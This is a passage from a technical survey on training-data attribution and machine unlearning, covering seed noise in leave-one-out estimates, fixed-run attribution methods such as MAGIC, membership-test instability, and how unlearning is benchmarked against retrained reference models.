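Two seeds per subset are enough to correct the score for seed noise. The differences between the two runs on each subset give an estimate of σ_ε², and subtracting half of it from the variance of the two-run averages gives an estimate of σ_F². With λ = 3.43 and two seeds, the noise multiplies the correlation by 0.61, so a measured correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a true one of about 0.49. Vary and colleagues were able to use this correction to reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. The correction works for a score averaged over many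 subsets and queries, but it doesn't recover the true result for any particular subset.

These ratios are for random subsets, and the ratio for single deletions is far higher. As a rough guide, if the subsets are random halves and the effects of the examples add up, the variance between random halves of N examples is N/4 times the variance between single deletions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that factor is 12,500, which would raise λ from 3.43 to about 43,000. A researcher would have to average about 43,000 unpaired runs per deletion to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

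### Examples that change the spread

So far, the aim has been to average the randomness away. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should describe how the whole distribution of possible models depends on the data. Let μ(D) be the distribution of a result, such as the probability of some answer, over training runs on D. They define the distributional influence of x as

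Δ(μ(D), μ(D ∖ {x}))

where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose every model trained with x gives an answer a probability of 0.5, while half of the models trained without x give it 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The table shows three choices of Δ for this case, with Y for the result without x and X for the result with it.

| Choice of Δ | What it measures | Influence of x |
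|---|---|---|
| Mean | E(X) − E(Y) | 0 |
| Variance | Var(Y) − Var(X) | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein | How far results must move to turn one distribution into the other | 0.4 |

Deleting x changes every model's answer by 0.4 here, but the expected leave-one-out effect is zero. As in the toy example with five sentences, no single run without x gives the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case of this in a regression task, where networks fit a curve to points with one input and one output. Deleting point x30 changed the average prediction at a test input the most. Deleting x31 changed the average only modestly but made the predictions from different runs much more spread out, and the Wasserstein measure ranked x31 as the most influential point. This may be because x31 fixed the height of the curve where the other points left it uncertain. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they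 predicted which training examples would change the variance but hardly the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

The researchers also ranked random deletions of 10% of the data by how much each changed the mean and how much it changed the variance, using 50 seeds per deletion. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% in one task and 11% in another, about what chance would give. This could mean that different deletions affect the mean and the variance. But a variance estimated from 50 seeds has an uncertainty of about 20%. If deleting a random tenth of the data changes the variance by less than that, the variance ranking is mostly noise.

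Detecting a change in spread can take even more runs than detecting a change in the mean. If results are normally distributed and deleting an example raises their standard deviation by 10%, it takes about 440 independent runs with the example and 440 without it for that change to be twice its standard error.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also revisited whether leave-one-out effects exist in neural networks. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, deleted single examples, and compared the results with predictions from a method that follows the effect of a small change in an example's weight through each training step. The correlation was close to zero with few seeds but approached 0.9 as the number grew into the hundreds, even though the runs with and without an example used unrelated seeds. They concluded that leave-one-out works but gives noisy results.

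This explains K and Søgaard's result better than the idea that single examples have no stable effect, and it fits the estimate of about 200 pairs for the digits. But the concrete dataset has only about a thousand examples, and the network trains quickly. A single web page among hundreds of millions would affect the outcome far less, and nobody can repeat a large pretraining run hundreds of times. An average over seeds also can't show what one released model learned from an example, because finding that out requires attribution in one fixed run.

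### Seeds in language-model pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much the seed matters in pretraining. It added nine runs with new seeds to the original run of each of five Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million weights. The resulting 50 runs are the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs at several model sizes. Each seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data.

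Overall accuracy on standard tests was mostly similar across seeds, but the individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between seeds (κ) peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If questions have four options and models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two models trained on identical data give different answers to 37.5% of the questions. If a researcher deleted a document, retrained with a new seed and found that a third of the answers had changed, that would not be evidence that the document mattered.

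Van der Wal and colleagues trained a model with 410 million weights ten times. Two of the runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusual accuracy. A researcher who picked two of the ten runs at random to compare would have a 38% chance of including at least one of these outliers. The smaller models had no such outliers, so tests on a small model may not reveal the problem.

Pairing pretraining runs is also harder than pairing Li and colleagues' runs. The Pythia software shuffles the documents, joins them into one stream, and cuts the stream into sequences of equal length. If a researcher deletes one document and runs the software again, all the text after it is divided into different sequences. To avoid this, the researcher would have to keep the document's place in the stream but exclude its tokens from training.

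### Membership verdicts that change between models

Membership tests depend on the run in the same way. Their usual scores average over many records and can be stable even when the results for single records change between runs. Hayes and colleagues examined this with 16.8 million web texts and 128 models. They trained each model on a random half of the texts, so each text was in the training data of about 64 models. They then ran a membership test on each model in turn, using the others as reference models.

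For each of these 64 models, the attack gives a probability that the text was in the training data, and a value above 0.5 counts as a correct verdict. The average over all texts was 0.543. For a single text, the standard deviation between models was 0.143 on average, over three times the distance from 0.543 to 0.5. If the values for a typical text follow a bell curve, the attack correctly identifies it as training data for about 62% of the models trained on it. The attack would then give the same verdict for two such models only 53% of the time.

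Some of this variation comes from the training data rather than the seed, because the models trained on different random halves of the texts, with different near-copies in them. Training all the models on the same half with different seeds would separate the two causes.

Some texts are easier to classify reliably. For many of them the average probability was above 0.6, and the texts the attack recognized most confidently tended to be longer and contain more unusual words. The attack can still fail on a particular model. When it was tested on 16 models of one size, the overall scores were similar, but on one model it failed badly at low false positive rates, which are the rates that matter for an accusation. An auditor with access to only one model couldn't tell whether the attack fails on that model.

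## Repeating one training run exactly, without the example

Complaints about training data usually concern one finished model, so Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ask how that particular model would have turned out without a given example. They fix everything that varies between runs, including the starting weights and the order of the data, so that training gives the same result every time. The reference model is the one this training produces when the example is left out.

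### Where the randomness goes

Give every training example i a weight w_i that multiplies its loss. A weight of 1 means ordinary training, and a weight of 0 removes the example. Let f(w) be a result of training with these weights, such as the loss on a query, and let g(w) be an attribution method's prediction of it. When f also depends on the seed, the expected squared error of the prediction is

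E[(g(w) − f(w))²] = (g(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The cross term is zero because f(w) differs from its mean by zero on average. Ilyas and Engstrom call the first part reducible, since a better method can shrink it. The second part is the variance between seeds, which nobody can predict from the data. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, even a perfect prediction of the mean will typically miss a single model's loss by about 0.05. In a deterministic run f(w) has only one value, so the second part is zero.

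Repeating the run exactly doesn't make the problem easier, because what used to be random is now part of the function f. If small changes to the data affect training unpredictably, f(w) changes erratically with the weights, and any simple prediction will have a large reducible error instead of irreducible error.

### Differentiating through a training run

MAGIC avoids retraining by using slopes. It calculates how fast the result changes as each example's weight changes, then assumes that the change continues in a straight line:

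g(w) = f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂w_i)(w_i − 1)

where f(1) is the result with all weights at 1. The predicted result without example i is therefore f(1) − ∂f/∂w_i.

A toy model shows how to get these slopes. Its output starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards a number in the training data. The numbers are 8, 2 and 8, in that order, so the output goes from 0 to 4, then 3, then 5.5. A weight w_i multiplies the size of step i. Changing w_i changes the output just after step i, and every later step halves the difference.

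| Step | Number read | Output before the step | Push from the example | Share left at the end | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | +4 | 0.25 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | +2.5 | 1 | +2.5 |

Without the first 8, the predicted output is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, and repeating the run without it gives exactly 4.5. The two 8s are identical, but the later one has more than twice the effect of the first.

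For a neural network, the calculation goes backwards through training in the same way:

1. Start with the finished model and calculate how the result depends on each of its weights.
2. Load the model's state before the last training step, along with the batch used in that step.
3. Calculate how each example in the batch affected the result through this step, and add that to the example's total.
4. Calculate how the result depends on the earlier state, then repeat from step 2 for the step before.

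Saving the model at every step would take far too much storage. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) introduces an algorithm called REPLAY that avoids this. Since training is deterministic, REPLAY can recreate any state by rerunning training from an earlier saved one. It divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and divides the segments again as it works backwards. For T training steps, it stores about k log_k(T) states and goes through training 1 + log_k(T) times. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, it stores about 64 states instead of 1,024 and goes through training three times.

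*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of removing an example from one particular run to a 2019 paper by Hara and colleagues, which removed an example from a single training step and kept all later batches the same. Influence functions, the usual way to estimate leave-one-out effects, use only the finished model and give identical copies of an example the same score, regardless of when the model trained on them. Wang and colleagues point out that an early document about quantum computing loses influence if the model later trains on similar documents. They also estimated the influence of each batch in a training run of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Influence was high very briefly at the start, then low for a long time, and rose again towards the end.

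### Why training has to be smooth

A slope describes the effect of a tiny change in weight, but a deletion takes the weight from 1 to 0. The prediction is accurate only if the slope hardly changes between those weights. In the toy model, the prediction is accurate for any single deletion but not for deleting both 8s together. The slopes predict an output of 5.5 − 3.5 = 2, while a real run using only the 2 ends at 1. Each copy's effect depends on whether the other is present, so adding the separate effects gives the wrong total.

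Ordinary neural networks can be much worse. Engstrom and colleagues found that slopes through standard training are often infinite and generally useless. To measure smoothness, they trained a model three times: on the original data, on data changed slightly in a random direction, and on data changed twice as far in that direction. If training is smooth, doubling the change moves the final weights further in the same direction. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, they improved smoothness by widening the network, scaling down its final outputs and normalizing signals before each layer's nonlinear step instead of after it. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best.

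### Tests against real retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score, but kept the seed fixed. When they deleted random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained a smoothed ResNet-9, the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on about 300,000 instruction examples. MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the deletions grew towards 20% of the data.

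The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, which are designed to predict an average over seeds. But MAGIC's own scores are remarkable, because Ilyas and Engstrom computed them by comparing its predictions with models they retrained.

Random deletions are also an easy test. A random 1% of a dataset rarely contains all the copies of anything, whereas someone who wants a song removed needs all its copies deleted together. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, makes this criticism of every method that adds up separate effects. Gunn trained microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to generate names, then deleted all 18 names containing an "x" and measured the loss on "max". A straight-line prediction wasn't accurate enough without extra terms for how the slopes change, which Gunn's method estimates from training runs with random changes to the example weights.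 The test used 500 random directions, each of which takes more computation than an ordinary training run, but the stored results can then be used to predict the effect of any small deletion on any query.

Gunn suggests that an artist could use such a method to find out whether a model would have produced a certain image without their work, once somebody has found all of that work in the training data.

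MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so attributing 1,000 answers would take as much as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) left MAGIC out of its comparison of attribution methods because MAGIC scales poorly to many queries.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) introduced SPELL, a version that needs less compute. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of queries as easily as a single query. When different queries depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen mixtures provide a lot of information about all of them. The table shows SPELL's scores on 500 queries, with MAGIC, which uses one pass per query, in the last column. The deletions are from the 2,048 passages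 of children's stories used to fine-tune a language model with 92 million weights.

| Model and share of data deleted | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes (MAGIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9, 5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Language model, 1% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| Language model, 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.996 |

Using a fifth of the backward passes thus gives about half the accuracy. That may be enough to find examples worth testing by actually retraining, but it's not enough to settle a dispute about a single example.

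### One changed bit

Repeating one run without the example is much less informative if training is unstable. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 many times, varying one source of randomness at a time. In one set of 100 runs, they fixed everything except a single starting weight, which they changed by one bit, the smallest change the computer could store.

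| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding by the hardware's software library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one bit made almost as much difference as choosing new starting weights. The result was similar in a small language model, but in a linear classifier the change altered no predictions. Summers and Dinneen conclude that any change to the weights, however slight, will cause at least as much variation as changing one bit.

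Deleting a training photograph changes the weights by far more than one bit during the first of the 500 passes through the data, so suppose that each deletion changes the model's label for 10.6% of test images. Then, for an average test image, deleting any one of about 5,300 of the 50,000 training photographs would change the label. Each of these effects is real, since repeating the run without that photograph would give a different label. But changing a single bit in the weights would often change the label too, so the effect is very weak evidence of what the model learned from the photograph.

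Because training is unstable, removing the example from its batch can also produce a different model than keeping it with a weight of zero, even when the two are mathematically equivalent. The calculations can round differently, and a difference in the last digit is enough to change the resulting model.

Often nobody can repeat the original run, even with all the data. Summers and Dinneen tested a library that normally allows small random rounding differences, because switching them off slows it by about 15%. If a developer left them on, nobody can compute the fixed-run answer for the finished model.

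A researcher can still test whether an example has an effect beyond disturbing the run by repeating the deletion in many runs that differ by one bit. If the label changes in 95% of them after the deletion, but in only 10% when nothing is deleted, the example clearly matters. However, this test averages over runs, which the fixed-run approach was meant to avoid.

### More stable training

Some training is less sensitive than this. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also fixed all the randomness and changed the weights once in each run, at different points in training. To check whether the changed and unchanged runs ended in the same region of good solutions, they mixed the two sets of final weights and saw whether the loss rose. Changing a single weight at the start reliably led to a different region, but the same change 0.5% of the way through training had much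 less effect. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network both reduced the initial instability, but even together they didn't remove it.

Pretrained models were orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning, but more pretraining didn't always help. On two language tasks, BERT was least stable when fine-tuned from its final checkpoint. The language model OLMo also became less stable with longer pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Two models in the same region can still disagree about individual examples, so this kind of stability doesn't guarantee a reliable answer about one query.

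MAGIC's results are the best evidence that a fixed-run answer can be informative. When 1% of the images were deleted, its straight-line predictions reached a correlation of 0.96, which would have been impossible if the deletions had scattered the results unpredictably. In these smoothed or fine-tuned models, the effect of a deletion depends predictably on which examples are deleted.

This only helps if the developer made training smooth from the start. Smoothing the procedure afterwards and running it again produces a different model, and the answer then applies to that model instead of the original. Ilyas and Engstrom also offer a simpler solution, in which they train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as a fixed starting point. Their method then ignores everything the model learned in those steps, so the reference model may already have been trained on the example. Wang and colleagues'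 estimates suggest that this early data can matter a great deal.

### Questions about one model and questions about a procedure

Averaging an example's fixed-run effect over many seeds gives its expected leave-one-out effect, which paired seeds estimate. You can't recover the effects in individual runs from this average, because opposite effects in different runs can cancel out.

The fixed-run answer suits an artist who wants to know whether their work caused a released model to produce a certain image, or an engineer tracing a fault in a model already in use. Both are asking about one particular model, not the models that other seeds would have produced. But if removing any one of thousands of unrelated records would also have changed the image, showing that the artist's work affected it hardly supports a special claim to credit or payment.

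A developer deciding whether to buy a dataset for the next model needs the average across seeds, and probably also the spread, because the next run will have a new seed. So does a researcher who wants to know how much a training method tends to memorize. Differential privacy is also a property of the training procedure.

Membership inference tests whether a developer trained a particular model on a record, but the test's false positive rate is a property of the procedure. The developer could instead repeat the original run without the record and compare the two models to see what the record changed, but would need to know already that the record was in the data.

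## The retrained model as the standard for unlearning

Developers use unlearning methods to avoid the expense of retraining. To test a method, researchers still retrain a model, at least on a small scale, and compare the unlearned model with the retrained one. Whether the method passes can depend on how they build the retrained model and what they compare.

### Starting from a pretrained model

The usual test for language models is TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, published profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes how researchers use them:

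1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on all 4,000 questions and answers.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same pretrained model, leaving out 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. This copy is the reference model.
3. Apply the unlearning method to the model from step 1, with the omitted authors as the forget set.
4. Compare the unlearned model with the reference model.

None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried unlearned the authors effectively.

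Both models in this comparison start from the same pretrained model and inherit everything it learned. The design works only because the forget set describes invented authors, so the pretrained model can't have been trained on text about them. If the forget set were the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", the reference model would skip them in fine-tuning but would start from a pretrained model that had probably already learned much of the song. Even the invented authors are no longer a safe choice for newer models, because the dataset has been public since January 2024 and may be in their pretraining data.

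*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) defines the ideal target as a model retrained from the same starting weights, whether those are random or pretrained. With pretrained weights, this standard suits a person whose data was used only in fine-tuning. If the pretraining corpus also contained the data, the retrained model has still seen it.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each model, the test takes the values that describe its answers to the forget-set questions and plots the share that falls below each level. It then finds the largest gap between the two curves. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of values came from the same distribution, and a high p-value counts as good forgetting.

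But a high p-value can also mean that there were too few questions to show a difference. The 1% forget set has 40 questions about two authors. With one value per question, a gap of 10 percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.99. With the 400 questions of the 10% set, the same gap gives 0.04. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1, but there could still be a gap of 10 percentage points.

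The test also pools the questions. Suppose the reference model has a value of 0.2 on one question and 0.8 on another, while the unlearned model has 0.8 and 0.2. The two curves are identical, so the test finds no difference, even though the models' values differ on both questions.

### 100 retrained models against 100 unlearned ones

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, avoid pooling by comparing models one record at a time. They work with image classifiers and, for each forget set, train 100 models without it. They also train models on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each, which gives 100 unlearned models. For every image, they record each model's margin, meaning how far its score for the correct label exceeds its scores for the others. They sort the margins into 20 bins between −100 and 100 and calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

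KL = Σ p_b · log(p_b / q_b)

where p_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and q_b is the share of unlearned models. If only one of the two groups has models in a bin, the other's share there is set to 0.00001 to keep the result finite. A score of 0 means that the shares match, and the maximum is about 12.

The table works out four invented cases for one photograph.

| Margins of 100 retrained models | Margins of 100 unlearned models | KL |
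|---|---|---|
| 50 in −10 to 0, 50 in 10 to 20 | 75 in −10 to 0, 25 in 10 to 20 | 0.14 |
| 50 in −10 to 0, 50 in 10 to 20 | 100 in 0 to 10 | 10.8 |
| 100 in −10 to 0 | 90 in −10 to 0, 10 in 20 to 30 | 0.11 |
| 90 in −10 to 0, 10 in 20 to 30 | 100 in −10 to 0 | 0.83 |

In the second row, both groups have an average margin of about 5, but the score is close to the maximum because no unlearned model behaves like any retrained one. Comparing averages would miss this, just as averaging over seeds can miss the effect of an example that changes only the spread.

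The third row shows a weakness in the score, which is only 0.11 even though one in ten unlearned models is still confident about the photograph and no retrained model is. The score is low because the formula weights each bin by the share of retrained models in it. Swapping the two groups, as in the fourth row, makes the score more than seven times as high. A method that occasionally fails to forget can therefore get a good score, which is a problem for anyone whose data it fails to remove.

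Comparing an unlearned model with retrained models can reveal damage that an older test, U-LiRA, misses. U-LiRA checks whether an attacker can distinguish records that a model unlearned from records it never trained on. A method can easily pass by damaging the model so badly that it treats all records alike. Georgiev and colleagues got a nearly perfect U-LiRA score with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set worse, but accuracy on other images dropped by 20%. The KL score reveals this damage only if researchers also calculate it for images outside the forget set. When Georgiev and colleagues chose the settings for gradient ascent using only its KL score on one forget set, the resulting classifier had an accuracy of 10.92%, about the same as guessing, compared with 88.46% for retrained models.

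Gradient ascent goes wrong because it has no target. It keeps raising the loss on an image even after the loss has reached the level a retrained model would have, and it reaches that level at different times for different images. Georgiev and colleagues instead fine-tune the original model to match a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a small part of the retain set. Since a retrained model is what they're trying to avoid needing, they estimate its outputs by data attribution:

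estimated output = original output − total estimated effect of the forgotten examples

If the original margin is 6 and three forgotten photographs contributed 2, 1 and 0.5 to it, the target margin is 2.5. The method came close to full retraining on the KL score, but the best estimates of the effects required training 20,000 models on random halves of the data. Georgiev and colleagues treat this training as work done once and reused for later deletion requests.

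They also call the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary". Any distribution of useful models would work if it doesn't depend on the forget set, even if the models were trained with a different algorithm. This seems right for a privacy guarantee, because a model can't reveal data that had no influence on it. But the privacy definition then allows more than one reference model, and a method could match one while failing against another.

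### One trained model, ten runs of unlearning

A hundred trained models per test is unusual. Researchers often train one model, apply the unlearning method to it several times with different seeds, and report the average. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* measured what this misses by training image classifiers with 75 seeds and running each unlearning method ten times on every one of them. With I trained models and J runs on each, the variance of the average result is

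(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where σ²_train is the variance between trained models and σ²_unlearn is the variance between unlearning runs on the same model. Increasing J shrinks only the second term.

When a method called UNSIR was used to unlearn a whole class of images, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs on the same model. A researcher who trains one model and unlearns ten times would calculate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from the spread of the ten results, but the true standard error is 6.4 points. Training ten models and unlearning once on each would reduce it to 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval two points wide would require 184 trained models on average, with three unlearning runs on each.

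Deterministic methods are the most misleading, because repeated runs on the same model give the same result and hide the variation between trained models. One such method, SSD, shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. Its forget accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points between trained models. That figure comes from a corrected version of the code whose settings the researchers didn't retune, so a tuned version might vary less. Other methods hardly varied when they had to forget a whole class. Retrained models typically varied less than unlearned ones, so more of the uncertainty comes from the model a method starts with than from the retrained reference.

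The problem also affects the TOFU benchmark. Gradient ascent on five versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each fine-tuned with a different seed, gave results that covered nearly the whole range of both forget quality and general usefulness. Five seeds are too few for precise estimates, but fine-tuning each model took only about ten minutes, so training time doesn't justify using only one.

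### The same training stages in a different order

Developers train language models in stages, for example on instructions, then on mathematics, then on when to refuse a request. The order of these stages can make two models differ more systematically than their seeds do. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this order can make the usual goal of unlearning unreachable for a large class of methods.

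They call the goal retrain equivalence. Let θ_u be the unlearned model, θ_r the retrained one and x_1 to x_m a set of test inputs. The distance between the models is the average squared difference between their predictions:

d(θ_u, θ_r) = (1/m) Σ ‖Pred(θ_u, x_i) − Pred(θ_r, x_i)‖²

Retrain equivalence requires this distance to be at most some tolerance ε. These methods are local, meaning they use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is the simplest of them.

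Yu and colleagues prove their result for a linear model trained in two stages, on dataset A and dataset B. Each stage minimizes

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where X and y are the inputs and outputs in that stage's data, θ_prev is the model from the previous stage, and μ controls how strongly training holds on to it. Because each stage starts from the last and stays near it, training on A and then B gives different weights from training on B and then A.

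Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, A pulls it towards 4, and B pulls it towards 8. With μ set to 1, each stage of training moves the weight halfway to its target. Training on A and then B moves it to 2 and then 5. Training on B and then A moves it to 4, where it stays. If somebody then asks the developer to remove B, retraining from 0 on A alone brings the weight to 2, whichever order the original training used. Gradient ascent on B instead pushes the weight away from 8, and with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies its distance from 8 by 1.2.

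| Steps of gradient ascent | Trained on A, then B | Trained on B, then A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 2.24 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.78 | −0.29 | 2.07 |
| 10 | −10.58 | −16.77 | 6.19 |

The general argument is the same. If Δ_t is the difference between the two models' weights after t steps, η the step size and X_U the inputs of the k forgotten examples, then

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U)^t Δ_0

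where I is the identity matrix. The correct outputs for the forgotten examples have dropped out, because they push both models equally. The part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forgotten inputs grows at every step, and the rest stays constant. The theorem states that after enough steps the distance between the two models' predictions is at least

C · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

for positive constants C and ρ. In the one-weight model, C is 1 and ρ is 0.2. If both models were within ε of the same retrained model, they could be at most 4ε apart. Once the bound exceeds 4ε, at least one of them must have missed.

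The example still has exactly one retrained model to aim for, at 2, and both models pass close to it. The model trained on A and then B does so at about step four, and the other at about step two. A developer who knew the training order could stop at the right step, but no fixed number of steps works for both orders. In a model with many weights, stopping at the right step may not be enough, because gradient ascent changes the model only in the directions of the forgotten inputs.

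The proof also assumes that both histories share one reference model. If someone asks to remove a few records from each stage instead of a whole stage, retraining each history in its original order gives a different reference model. Two unlearned models could then be far apart and both be correct.

Yu and colleagues avoid this complication in their experiments with language models. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets: general instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three always came in the same order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then applied unlearning to the refusal data. Removing the refusal stage leaves the same training sequence in all four cases, so all four have the same reference model, apart from the seed.

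The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusing fell in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after one pass of unlearning. NPO and SimNPO are similar to gradient ascent, but their updates shrink as a text becomes less probable.

| Position of the refusal stage | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
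| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unlearning was slowest straight after the refusal stage in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, a pattern too regular for random seeds alone to explain. Side effects also depended on the order. In the 13-billion-weight Llama, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems after gradient ascent differed by 24 points between orders. Two models could start with nearly identical predictions and then diverge, so a developer can't infer a model's training history from its behaviour before choosing how long to run the method.

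The training order also affected whether unlearning an answer removed its paraphrase. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on two wordings of an unsafe answer and a refusal for each of 40 questions, in all six possible orders. They then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. In four orders only that wording became unlikely, and in the other two the paraphrase did too.

In these experiments, Yu and colleagues compared the four orders with each other but didn't train the reference model. The results therefore show that at most one order can match it closely, but not which order comes closest or how close it comes. Their argument also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, or developers who prepare for unlearning during training. Access to the retain set removes the theorem's obstacle but doesn't guarantee a match with the retrained model. In the one-weight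 example, continuing to train on A would move the model at 5 towards 4, the value A pulls towards, and leave the other model at 4. The two would then agree with each other, but not with the retrained model at 2.

### Similar records in the retain set

Georgiev and colleagues point out that if the forget and retain sets contain similar records, a retrained model's loss can rise on the retained records, because it has fewer similar examples to learn from. Its loss on the forgotten records may barely rise, because it can still generalize from similar records in the retain set. Many methods that use the retain set instead assume that the model should get worse on forgotten records and stay the same on retained ones. For random forget sets, Georgiev and colleagues found it enough to estimate each forgotten image's effect on itself. For sets of related images, such as dogs facing the same way,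 they also had to estimate the images' effects on one another.

In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning reduces accuracy on retained photographs that resemble the forgotten ones. They applied unlearning to a CIFAR-10 classifier to remove the influence of 5,000 of its 40,000 training photographs. For each of the 5,000, they used the classifier's internal representations to find the most similar retained photograph of the same class, which gave 4,575 different photographs. They then compared the accuracy of unlearned models on this set with that of a model retrained without the 5,000.

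An existing method, which resets the weights that matter most for the forget set and trains them again, fell 0.31 points short of the retrained model on the similar photographs, according to the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 0.49, but in the table that is the figure for the whole retain set. A new version, which leaves alone weights that also matter for retained images, fell 0.04 points short. The gap between the two methods is about 12 of the 4,575 photographs, and another random seed might change it.

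The retrained model labelled every retained photograph correctly, as classifiers usually do with their own training data, so accuracy can't show whether it became less confident about those that closely resembled a deleted photograph. Comparing margins could show this.

The retrained model also differs from the original in more than its data. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues trained the original model for 50 passes and the retrained model for 35. Accuracy on new images was 89.87% for the original and 85.91% for the retrained model. Some of that drop may come from the shorter training, and an unlearning method that preserved the original accuracy would appear to miss its target by four points.

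### Deletions that the test can't see

Even with a perfect reference, a test can fail to detect that a record is gone. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* by applying tests to models retrained without the record, where any failure to detect the deletion is an error in the test.

In one experiment by Luo and colleagues, a model learns to produce coloured shapes from training data that contains each of the 256 pairings of 16 colours and 16 shapes once. A model retrained without the red circle produces the other 255 pairs about equally often. The tester draws 1,020 samples and tries to identify the missing pair. Luo and colleagues count a deletion as detectable if the test recognizes it at least 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when any other pair was deleted instead.

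A tester who counts whole pairs should see each remaining pair about four times and the red circle almost never. A remaining pair is missing by chance in only 1.8% of trials. Counting whole pairs detected all 256 deletions, while counting colours and shapes separately on the same samples detected none. Deleting the red circle lowers the expected number of red shapes from 64 to 60, but chance alone moves that number by seven or eight, and deleting the red triangle lowers the expected number by the same amount.

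Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on such tests. Suppose a test calculates a score for each of n possible deletions as a weighted sum of the same r independent measurements. Let ρ be the strongest response of any score to the wrong deletion, as a fraction of its response to the right one. Then

r ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

Separate counts give only 30 independent measurements for 256 deletions, so ρ must be at least 0.172. In the experiment, ρ was 0.775, and counting pairs reduced it to 0.004.

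The problem also occurs outside toy data. Luo and colleagues trained 502 models on two datasets and ran membership tests on them. For 7.8% of the records in one analysis, the test detected the deletion only when it also used the part of the model's internal representation that doesn't determine its predictions. Tests based only on predictions would have found no change for these records.

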